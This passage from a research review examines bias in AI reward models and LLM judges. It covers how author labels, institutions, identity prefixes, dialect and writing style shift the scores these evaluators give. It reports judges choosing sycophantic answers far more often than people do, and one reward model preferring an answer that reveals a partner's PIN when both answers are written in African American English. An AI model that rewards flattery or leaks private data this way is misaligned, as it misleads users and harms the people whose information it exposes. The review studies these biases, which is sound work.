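cross-influence = accuracy with p₁ on the better answer and p₂ on the worse one − accuracy with no prefixes

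For a reward model built on Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, the auto-influence of "I am a woman" over "I am a man" was 0.405. The woman's version therefore won for about 90% of identical answers. It also beat the same answer with no prefix 99% of the time. The effect on accuracy was much smaller:

| Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79.1% |
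| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | 84.9% |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | 69.9% |
| None | "I am a woman" | 61.1% |

Race had a similar effect in this model. When the same answer was given both prefixes, the "I am black" version scored higher than the "I am white" version 79% of the time. Accuracy rose by 7 points when the better answer had the Black prefix and the worse answer had the White one, and fell by 10 points when the prefixes were swapped.

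### What a win rate measures

A win rate shows how consistently a reward model favours a cue, but not by how much. Suppose a prefix adds 0.01 to the score of every answer. An answer with the prefix would always beat the same answer without it, but the prefix would almost never make a worse answer outscore a better one. Another prefix might add two points to 60% of answers and subtract two points from the rest. Its win rate would be 60%, but it could reverse a large share of decisions.

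Cross-influence comes closer to measuring the size of a bias, because a prefix on the worse answer changes the verdict only if it adds more to the score than the difference in quality does. In the Llama 2 model, moving "I am a woman" from the better answer to the worse one lowered accuracy by 15 points. That effect is much smaller than a 90% win rate suggests, but moving the prefix still changed at least one verdict in seven.

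The experiment differs from ordinary practice in two ways. These reward models read both answers in a single input, whereas a standard reward model scores each one separately. When the answers are otherwise identical, only the prefix distinguishes them, so reading them together may exaggerate its effect, much as direct comparison amplified other preferences in LLM judges. The prefixes are also unnatural. People on a legal forum sometimes say who they are, but a chatbot doesn't start its answer by saying it is a woman. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the prefixes as a diagnostic tool.

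The direction of the bias also changed with the training data. Reward models trained on the Reddit data generally preferred any prefix to none, and "black" to "white". Those trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written responses did best with no prefix and tended to prefer "white" to "black". The underlying language models had favoured different prefixes before this training, and training on the Reddit data made them more alike. This is fairly good evidence that the preferences came mostly from the data. However, all the models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

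### Newer reward models

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran a more natural response-side test on 27 models and studied five from 2024 in detail. They used WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, and changed only the pronoun. An older version of Skywork's reward model than the one tested with Black and White users scored the male sentence at least as high as the female one in 73% of 240 pairs. Eurus and InternLM2 favoured the female sentence in 65% and 60% of pairs. ArmoRM and INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, showed no clear preference.

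The Skywork model's figure depended on the wording of the prompt. It dropped from 73% to 61% when the researchers added an explicit instruction to complete the text. The constant can't explain this drop, because it cancels when two sentences are scored under the same prompt, so the instruction must have changed how the model compared them.

Like win rates, these percentages measure consistency. Raw score gaps can't be compared between models because each model has its own scale. Averaged across occupations, the absolute gap between male and female sentences was 0.07 points for InternLM2 and 27 points for Eurus, but this doesn't mean that Eurus was hundreds of times more biased. Dividing the effect of the pronoun by the same model's typical score difference between a good and a bad answer could make the gaps comparable.

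A model can also pass one test and fail another. ArmoRM was almost perfectly balanced on pronouns, but about two times in three it scored a continuation that fitted a gender stereotype above one that contradicted it. Of 16 dedicated reward models in the larger group, 12 significantly favored the stereotype and none favored the opposite. The continuations differ in content as well as in a cue, so this isn't a matched-pair test, but it suggests that a model with no overall preference for men or women may still favor them in different roles, as résumé screeners did across occupations.

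Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched for biases without choosing any cues in advance. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Some terms for minority groups ranked near the bottom, among words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may have taught the models to avoid the terms themselves. All the answers share one prompt, so a constant added to every score for that prompt doesn't affect the comparison. But a group's name is a strange answer to that question, and a low score is hard to interpret without the score of a comparable term for a majority group.

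None of these tests swapped people's names, and no published audit of a recent reward model seems to have done so. Testing names in responses would be simple. The auditor could take real answers that mention a doctor, an author or a job candidate, change only the person's name, and compare the scores under the same prompt. To test names in the user's prompt, the auditor would need to score several answers per prompt and check whether the score gaps between them change with the name. Both versions could use lists of names already tested for résumé audits.

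## Do judges favour certain authors, institutions or sources?

LLM judges score the same text differently when only its supposed author or source changes. The average change is usually small, often 1% or 2% of the scale. The change for a single text can be several times larger, and its direction can differ from one text to the next.

### One text, six filenames

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, ran the audit closest to the résumé design. It used four texts that Popov had written without AI and never put online: an article about junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a passage from a book, and an exam answer about Cournot competition, an economic model of rivalry between firms. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) marked the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either "Document" alone or "Document" with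 a source added (Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model marked each text 152 times under each filename, giving 10,944 marks in total.

Popov registered five comparisons in advance. The table gives the average differences in points:

| Comparison | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI names minus the average of Sergey and no name | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
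| The judge's own family minus rival AI names | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Rival AI names minus no name | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| Chen minus the average of Sergey and no name | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.01* |
| Chen minus Sergey | 0.00* | −0.05 | −0.05 |

*\*Not statistically significant.*

A typical label effect was 0.1 to 0.2 points. That is more than it sounds, because all the marks fell between 2.5 and 6.8.

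The last two rows together show that a file from Sergey beat a file with no name by about 0.12 points with Sol, 0.25 with Sonnet and 0.09 with Argon. On average, Sonnet gave files with AI names the same marks as files from Sergey, and gave lower marks only to the file with no name. Those lower marks explain Sonnet's positive figure in the first row, which Popov reads as a preference for AI labels over human ones.

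None of the judges penalised Chen heavily, but this result depends on a single name. Chen was compared with Sergey, which isn't a typical English name either, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the judges would treat Chen beside a name like Emily.

### Effects that change sign from text to text

The averages hide much larger effects on individual texts. These are some of them, in points:

| Judge and comparison | Assignment | Book | Chess | Exam answer |
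|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, Claude minus rival AI names | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 |
| Sonnet, rival AI names minus no name | −0.11 | +0.52 | +0.77 | −0.07 |
| Argon, Chen minus Sergey | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01* | +0.24 |
| Sol, AI names minus the average of Sergey and no name | −0.07 | −0.23 | −0.05 | −0.02* |

*\*Not significant at the 1% level.*

Chance explains little of this variation, because each entry is based on hundreds of marks. When the filename credited Claude, Sonnet marked the exam answer higher and the book passage lower. Three marks, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of those it gave, so a label mostly changed how often it chose one of these over another.

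The average for Sonnet's own label, −0.10, has a reported standard error of 0.02, which covers only the uncertainty about these four texts. If the four are a sample of all the texts Sonnet might judge, the standard error is about 0.30, and the average is almost no use for predicting the result on the next text. Popov says that four texts are too few to allow for clustering by text in the main analysis.

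The effect of Claude's name also depended on how the text reached the model. The service Popov used to contact the models removed filenames from uploads, so Popov typed the filename into the prompt. Sonnet then gave the exam answer an average of 3.56 with no name and 4.25 with Claude's. When Popov pasted the same prompt into Anthropic's own software, the averages were almost identical, at 5.57 with no name and 5.58 with Claude's. When Popov uploaded real files there, Claude's name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check on one document, but it suggests that auditors should test a judge inside the software that will run it.

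### How much of the bias is persistent?

Popov ran a second study on 90 texts because the four in the first might have been unusual. The three models each wrote a text for 30 briefs, on topics including Brexit and espresso, and then marked all the texts 12 times under eight filenames. The two new filenames added "v2" and the name Catherine.

The analysis split the effect of labels into two parts. The persistent part is a label's average effect across all texts, for example if Argon always takes 0.2 points off for "ChatGPT". The document-specific part is how far the label's effect on each text departs from that average. In the first study, the standard deviation of Sonnet's persistent effects was 0.11 points, and that of its document-specific effects was 0.22. The corresponding variances are about 0.012 and 0.048, so the persistent part accounted for roughly a fifth of the total variance.

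| Judge | Persistent share, 4 human texts | Persistent share, 90 AI texts | 95% interval, 90 AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 64% | 59–70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% | 18% | 13–26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 63% | 58–69% |

The shares barely changed, although the estimates from the four human texts alone are very imprecise. Popov describes the document-specific bias as at least as large as the persistent one, which is true for Sonnet but not for the other two judges.

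An audit that reports only an average gap measures only the persistent part of the label's effect. When a judge marks a writer's work once, both parts affect the mark, and with a judge like Sonnet the average would miss most of the label's effect on that writer.

The second study's results for AI names were also more consistent. All three judges marked texts with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with human names, even though AI had written every text.

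### A judge's own work and a judge's own name

The three judges had written the 90 texts, so Popov could separate the effect of true authorship from that of the label. Popov predicted the mark each judge should give its own family's texts without a label, based on how strictly it marked the other two writers and how the other two judges marked its family's texts. Argon marked its family's texts 0.55 points above the prediction, Sol 0.34 above, and Sonnet 0.28 below.

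The name on the file mattered less. When a judge's own model family had written the text, labelling it with that family's name instead of a rival's raised the score by 0.16 points with Argon, 0.02 with Sol, and no detectable amount with Sonnet. Argon and Sol therefore seem to respond mainly to the writing. This could mean only that each model writes to the standard it judges by, which could also explain why models prefer résumés they wrote.

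*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models choose story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Ten models from 2025 and 2026 each chose 20 elements, 30 times. Their selections were still recognisable, as a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7.

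Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. This self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and each selection's quality, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. A separate analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average. However, self-preference varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some may well favour their own selections while others mark them down.

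Labels had a clearer effect. A selection described as "your own" scored 0.43 points higher than the same selection described as the work of another language model, regardless of who had chosen it. All ten judges showed this pattern. Compared with no label, six judges raised the score for "your own" and lowered it for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised it for the first label, GPT-5.5 only lowered it for the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered it for both.

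Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, which the judges rated from 1 to 10. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Popov found no such general preference for a judge's own name. The wording may explain the difference, because a judge has to recognise that "Claude" in a filename refers to itself, but does not have to make that connection when a text is labelled "your own". The "your own" label is common in practice, because developers often ask a model to criticise and revise its own draft and may label the draft that way in the prompt.

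A label can also suggest that a source is good or bad. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of identical answers to questions from nine benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the GPT-2 label lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points out of 10, ranging from 0.18 to 0.55 between benchmarks, while the GPT-4 label barely raised them. The judge may score unlabelled answers as if a capable author wrote them.

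The effect was larger when a note credited the answer to "an extremist", which lowered the score by 0.94 points on average and by about two points on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Most of the other questions were about subjects such as arithmetic or science, where the author's politics should not affect whether an answer is right. However, Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and negative cues overall changed the larger GPT-4.1's scores less than half as much.

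### Harvard, Stanford and two state universities

Most of the research on institutions concerns peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal accepts it. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten recent articles in the physical, biological and social sciences from a leading multidisciplinary journal. They randomly assigned each article one of 40 invented authors and one of four universities. Two were prestigious, Harvard and Stanford, and two were less prestigious universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus.

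GPT-4o-mini first acted as a journal's editor, giving a quality score and a yes-or-no verdict, and then as a specialist reviewer, giving a score, comments and a recommendation. With 50 repetitions of each combination, plus some papers without an author, this produced 402,500 responses. The model dates from July 2024, so the results don't show how current models behave.

A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.045). Howell and colleagues then tested each field and several combinations of traits separately, and corrected for the number of tests:

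| Effect of a less prestigious university | Size | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Editor's score, biological sciences | −1.1% | Yes |
| Editor's score, social sciences | −1.7% | Yes |
| Reviewer's score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Reviewer's score, biological sciences | −1.1% | No |
| Reviewer's rejections, biological sciences | +1.6 points | No |
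| Change in women's score relative to men's, reviewer | −0.6% | Yes |
| Change in women's rejections relative to men's, reviewer | +1.6 points | Yes |

The last two rows mean that women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. Averaged over all four universities, gender and race changed the scores by 0.3% or less.

The rejection results probably understate how much an author's name or university would matter at a real journal. All ten papers had already passed peer review, so most were far above the model's standard for acceptance, and a name or university had little chance of changing the verdict. As an editor, the model rejected 10% of submissions, all in biology, and the rate hardly changed with the name or university. The model seems to have rejected the same one of the ten papers nearly every time.

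Howell and colleagues also emphasise that naming any author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with naming none. This difference could easily be chance. The model gave only 500 recommendations on papers without an author, and about 41 were rejections, compared with the 33 or 34 expected at the overall rejection rate.

### Other audits of peer review

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a major conference. It compared the models' ratings of papers under affiliations with eight highly ranked institutions, including MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State. All nine models favoured the higher-ranked institutions. GPT-4o-mini gave accepted papers better ratings under the higher-ranked affiliation in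 15.3% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, with ties in the rest.

They also calculated a soft rating for seven of the models, which averages all the ratings a model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If a model has a 60% chance of answering 6 and a 40% chance of answering 7, the soft rating is 6.4. Ministral 8B favoured the stronger institutions in 4.3% of comparisons when its ordinary ratings were used, but in 68.6% when its soft ratings were used. Macharla Vasu and colleagues take this as a sign that training has hidden a bias without removing it.

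A simpler explanation is that ordinary ratings are whole numbers, so small differences usually end in a tie, while soft ratings break ties at the second decimal place. Excluding ties, the stronger institutions won 74% of comparisons with ordinary ratings and 72% with soft ratings, so the soft ratings showed the same preference in more detail.

Some affiliations changed decisions. QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of the papers it would otherwise have rejected when they came from a stronger institution, and 17.5% when they came from a weaker one. Every model gave higher ratings when the author had a long publication record, and nearly all did when the author held a senior position. The effects of gender were small and inconsistent.

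*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,910 evaluations of economics papers by four models released in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated papers higher when they carried the name of a leading male economist or an elite university than when they carried no name. In a separate experiment without names, all four models gave higher scores to papers from higher-ranked journals, so they could judge at least some of a paper's quality from its text.

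### Prestige or country?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their invented authors names that matched each institution's country, so a paper from Midlands State University carried a Zimbabwean name. Three of their eight weaker institutions were in Africa, and none of the stronger ones were. The result therefore combines the effects of prestige, country and the ethnic associations of the name.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the first two. They had four models rate candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans, grants and policy projects from 0 to 10. The candidates' credentials were the same and only their names and universities changed. These were the average scores:

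| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT, 7.76 | UNAM (Mexico), 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State, 7.47 | Guayaquil (Ecuador), 7.45 |

The prestige effect, the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, is 0.185 points. The country effect, the average of the left column minus the average of the right, is 0.126 points. Both are statistically significant, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country.

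The design can't support that ranking. The difference between the prestige and country effects equals UNAM's score minus Framingham State's, which is 0.058 points, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.19. The three universities other than MIT scored within 0.08 points of each other, so a bonus for MIT alone would explain most of both effects. Separating the effects would take several universities for each combination of prestige and country.

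The audit included one model from late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed a prestige effect of 0.24 points and almost no country effect. None of the models reacted significantly to whether the candidate's name was English, Latin American or Arabic. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache attribute this to training against ethnic bias, which they think developers haven't extended to prestige. Howell and colleagues suggest the same explanation, which is plausible, but neither team tested it.

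Nationality can matter more when the text is political. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements. Agreement fell when the prompt attributed a statement to a person from China. In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, agreed less with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty when it was attributed to a Chinese person.

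### Statements of race, gender and authority

JudgeBiasBench is a benchmark that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. It tests both judges and reward models on pairs of answers that people have already ranked. For race and gender, the researchers added a sentence such as "I am black" or "I am a woman" to the better answer. For authority, they added citations or references to the worse answer and toned them down in the better one. They then counted how many of an evaluator's correct choices became wrong:

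| Evaluator | Gender | Race | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3% | 12.7% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini | 18.9% | 25.5% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.4% | 16.9% | 5.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 19.0% | 18.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 33.5% | 55.0% | 9.8% |

These evaluators all date from 2025 or earlier. Unlike the prefix test by Kumar and colleagues, the test by Zhou and colleagues never compares one group with another, so its figures don't establish their conclusion that reward models are especially vulnerable to race and gender bias. An evaluator might reasonably mark down an answer to a coding question for opening with any irrelevant sentence of this kind.

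The percentages also leave out the choices that changed from wrong to right. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The net loss was 93 out of 4,504 choices, or about 2%, although the benchmark's measure gives 10.2%. Much of that 10.2% may be ordinary inconsistency.

The authority results are easier to interpret because an invented reference is no reason to prefer a worse answer. Recent general-purpose models and the newer Skywork reward models mostly kept their correct choices when the worse answer included one. Prometheus-7B-V2.0, an older model trained specifically as a judge, changed 62.5% of its correct choices.

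### How human reviewers compare

Human reviewers also respond to authors' names. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), which Pataranutaporn and colleagues summarise, Jürgen Huber and colleagues reported a field experiment in which they invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. They varied which author's name the reviewers saw. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the junior author's name.

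Assuming equal spread, the difference between the two authors was equivalent to about 1.15 standard deviations, while the difference between the two groups of universities in GPT-4o-mini's rejections was equivalent to about 0.04. This doesn't show that models are fairer than people, because a Nobel prize is a far stronger cue than a university, and the human reviewers and the model did not review the same papers.

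In an earlier experiment, *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (1991), Rebecca Blank randomly varied whether reviewers for the American Economic Review knew who had written a paper. By her summary, hiding names lowered acceptance rates for authors at universities just below the top and for those outside universities, but made little difference at the very top and at the bottom. The effect didn't differ significantly between men and women. Later papers describe the result differently: Howell and colleagues say that hiding names lowered acceptance rates for the top-ranked institutions, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that it modestly helped women and authors from lower-ranked institutions.

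### Removing the name may not be enough

Hiding names from human reviewers often fails, because reviewers recognise well-known authors or have already seen an early version of the paper online. In principle, names are easier to hide from a model, because it has only the text it is given, but the paper may have been in its training data. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from the ten papers in their study, GPT-4o-mini could still correctly name who wrote six of them. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended. The model had probably learned about them from early versions and news coverage.

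The researchers changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors. This was sensible, although a model that can't name an author might still recognise a paper as well known. Without this step, the model may already associate the paper with someone other than the invented author on the label, which could weaken the label's effect or confuse the model.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to prevent models from recognising the papers by using models released before the submission deadline. However, that deadline was in October 2024, and two of the models they list, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, came out in early 2025. Many papers also circulate before they reach a conference, so release dates don't rule out recognition. Asking each model to name the papers' authors would be a better check.

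### When is an affiliation evidence?

A university or a journal can be a useful clue to quality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which David Laband and Michael Piette found that journals accepted more papers from authors with ties to the editors, but that other researchers also cited those papers more. The editors may have been using their connections to find good work. An institution's reputation is also hard to separate from the real advantages it gives its researchers, such as money and equipment.

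Howell and colleagues argue that this defence fails in an audit. Every version of a paper has the same content, so the university adds no information about the work and can only signal status. This is true within the experiment, because the researchers assigned the universities at random. But the model doesn't have that information, and it might use the university to predict things the text can't show, such as whether the authors collected the data as they describe or left out failed experiments. That is statistical discrimination, which an audit can't distinguish from a plain preference for Harvard.

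Even when the text contains everything relevant, a judge that misreads texts could improve its accuracy by relying partly on the source. Suppose that papers from group A deserve 6.5 on average and papers from group B 5.5. Let q be the standard deviation of true quality within each group and e the standard deviation of the judge's reading errors. The most accurate judge would combine its own reading with the group average, and identical papers would then get scores that differ by

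gap = (6.5 − 5.5) × e² / (e² + q²)

If e and q are both 1, the gap is half a point, but it falls to 0.06 if the judge reads more carefully and e drops to 0.25. A judge that uses affiliation as evidence should therefore rely on it less as its reading improves. An auditor could test this by comparing stronger and weaker judges on the same papers, or by checking whether the gap shrinks when the judge has the full paper instead of the abstract.

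The reason for the judgement matters as well. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found that candidates who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than those who had published in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. This was more than five times the effect of the university in the same experiment. The models couldn't read the candidates' papers, and *Nature* rejects most of what it receives, so some difference was reasonable. It is harder to defend a review that lists the university as a strength of a paper the model has just read, as one quoted by Macharla Vasu and colleagues does: "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

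The judges' reliance on the source is hardest to defend in Popov's experiment, because they had the whole text and had to assess only the quality of the writing, which doesn't depend on unseen data or equipment. A source's reputation would also be expected to move scores in a fairly consistent direction, so it can't easily explain why Claude's name raised the mark Sonnet gave an exam answer by 0.75 points but lowered the mark it gave a book passage by 0.56.

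A journal or developer may decide to ignore an author's institution or a cited source even when it is an accurate clue to quality. A reviewer who trusts Harvard, for example, makes it easier for Harvard's researchers to publish, which then adds to Harvard's reputation. AI training has a more basic problem, because a language model can attach any source to its answer. A journal can confirm where an author works, but a model's source label is evidence only if the judge looks the source up.

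## Do evaluators favour certain ways of writing?

Even after an auditor deletes an author's name and university from a text, its vocabulary, grammar, length and layout can affect the score, and some of these features also hint at who the author is.

Style is harder to audit than a name, because making an answer more formal changes most of its sentences. As with the résumés that language models rewrote, a higher score could come from an accidental change, such as corrected spelling or a missing example. An evaluator should also respond to some differences in style, because a clear answer is better than a muddled one.

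### Rewriting twice

Auditors often ask a language model to do the rewriting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too, even when they told it to change only one feature. They therefore have the model rewrite the text a second time to reverse the first change, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

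They tested this on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't matter to a reward model, which was whether the review starts with a vowel. They deliberately added typos to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

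Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, the correct result, because GPT-4o had tidied both rewrites and the effect of the typos cancelled. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimated penalty for vowels grew with the single-rewrite method but stayed close to zero with the double rewrite. The method is also cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

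RATE depends on two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for vowels but doubtful for dialect. Suppose a reward model ignores dialect and takes two points off any text with typos. If the rewriting model produces clean text in standard English but adds typos to a quarter of the texts it writes in another dialect, RATE will report a dialect penalty of half a point that doesn't exist.

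The second assumption is that the accidental changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. If jargon lowers the score more in a polished answer than in a sloppy one, RATE will measure its effect in polished answers, because the rewriting model has polished both versions. The effect may be different in the answers the evaluator usually scores.

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models of 2024 and found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Long answers often differ from short ones in other ways that reward models favour, so some of the apparent bias towards length probably came from those differences.

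### Length, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites formed a pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

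The researchers tested four reward models and three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

That last figure can mislead, because if people barely care which of two answers they get, their majority vote is close to random, and even an unbiased model will disagree with it about half the time. Comparing how often people and models chose the version with the feature is more informative. People chose the sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models were close to that, but the judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models also chose answers with lists about as often as people did. But on jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs and chose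 the jargon-filled or vague version far more often.

The training data may explain part of this. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 of its records, when only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. This slight preference for jargon seems to have become much stronger in the models, though the study didn't retrain a model on balanced data to confirm the cause.

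Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took records in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept it labelled as rejected. After further training on these records, mixed with ordinary ones, the average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement with people fell for three features and rose for two:

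| Feature | Change in disagreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The increases occurred because the new records always put the feature in the worse answer, which trains a model to mark it down whether or not it was a problem. The reward models had already favoured lists about as much as people did and chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, so the extra training made their preference for both too weak. Developers who use this method should first check that the evaluator favours the feature more than people do.

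### Judging people by their dialect

Unlike list formatting, dialect can reveal a writer's background, which makes it relevant to an audit of discrimination. African American English, which some linguists call African American Language, has its own consistent grammar. For example, speakers can leave out "is" in some sentences. Many readers nevertheless treat the dialect as faulty English.

Psychologists have studied attitudes towards languages and dialects since 1960 with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and rate the speaker. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They showed models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in mainstream English, and measured the probability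 the models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the author.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models linked African American English with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt stated the person's race instead, the associations were more favourable. Training on human feedback widened this gap. An audit that only stated race or used names could therefore have missed the bias.

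Abdullah and Orji ran a similar test on ten open models, with prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. They used 260 statements in four versions: mainstream English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average. The increase was 3% for tenants but more than 20% for neighbours and roommates. All ten models showed an increase for roommates.

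A control in the same study replaced the statement with a trivial fact about the person, such as liking red or blue. This moved the probabilities almost as much as dialect did, so any change of wording would produce most of the raw change. The adjectives also don't always form a coherent stereotype. For example, Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate. Still, the models agreed on the direction of the change for African American English, which chance variation in each model wouldn't explain.

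A model may associate a dialect with negative adjectives without giving its speakers worse scores, so an auditor has to test the evaluator's output directly.

### Dialect in reward models

The most detailed test of this kind is *Rejected Dialects* (2025), an audit of 17 reward models by Mire, Aysola and colleagues. They took RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 examples. They then used fixed rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. Some rules changed the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". Others changed the spelling to suggest pronunciation.

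The first experiment put both answers in the same dialect and tested whether the reward model still scored the better one higher. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. For the question about the PIN, one model preferred the refusal when both answers were in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that revealed the PIN when both were in African American English.

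This result is more about understanding than preference. It means a reward model would give less reliable training signals about conversations in African American English, even if it favoured neither dialect.

The second experiment compared the scores of the same text in both dialects. It used the translated answers and 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets in African American English that other people had rewritten in mainstream English. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the model favoured mainstream English.

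| | Rule-based translations | Pairs written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Usual original version | Mainstream English | African American English |
| Type of text | Answers to prompts | Tweets and other informal text, with no prompt |
| Models favouring mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| Models favouring African American English | 0 | 9 |
| Models with no clear preference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of effect sizes | +0.44 to +1.03 | −0.65 to +0.34 |

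The contrast casts doubt on the large effects in the first column. Linguistics students who spoke African American English said that the pronunciation rules preserved meaning well, but rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. One translated answer changed "upload" to "uploat", which a reward model that penalises typos would mark down regardless of how it scores dialect.

In both sets, more models favoured the original version than the translated one. Averaged over the 17 models, the preference for mainstream English was 0.68 in the first set and −0.07 in the second. If translation hurt a text equally in each set, the effect of dialect itself would be halfway between them, at about 0.3. This is only an illustration, because fixed rules and human writers make different mistakes, but it shows how a real preference for mainstream English could exist in both sets and be visible in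 only one.

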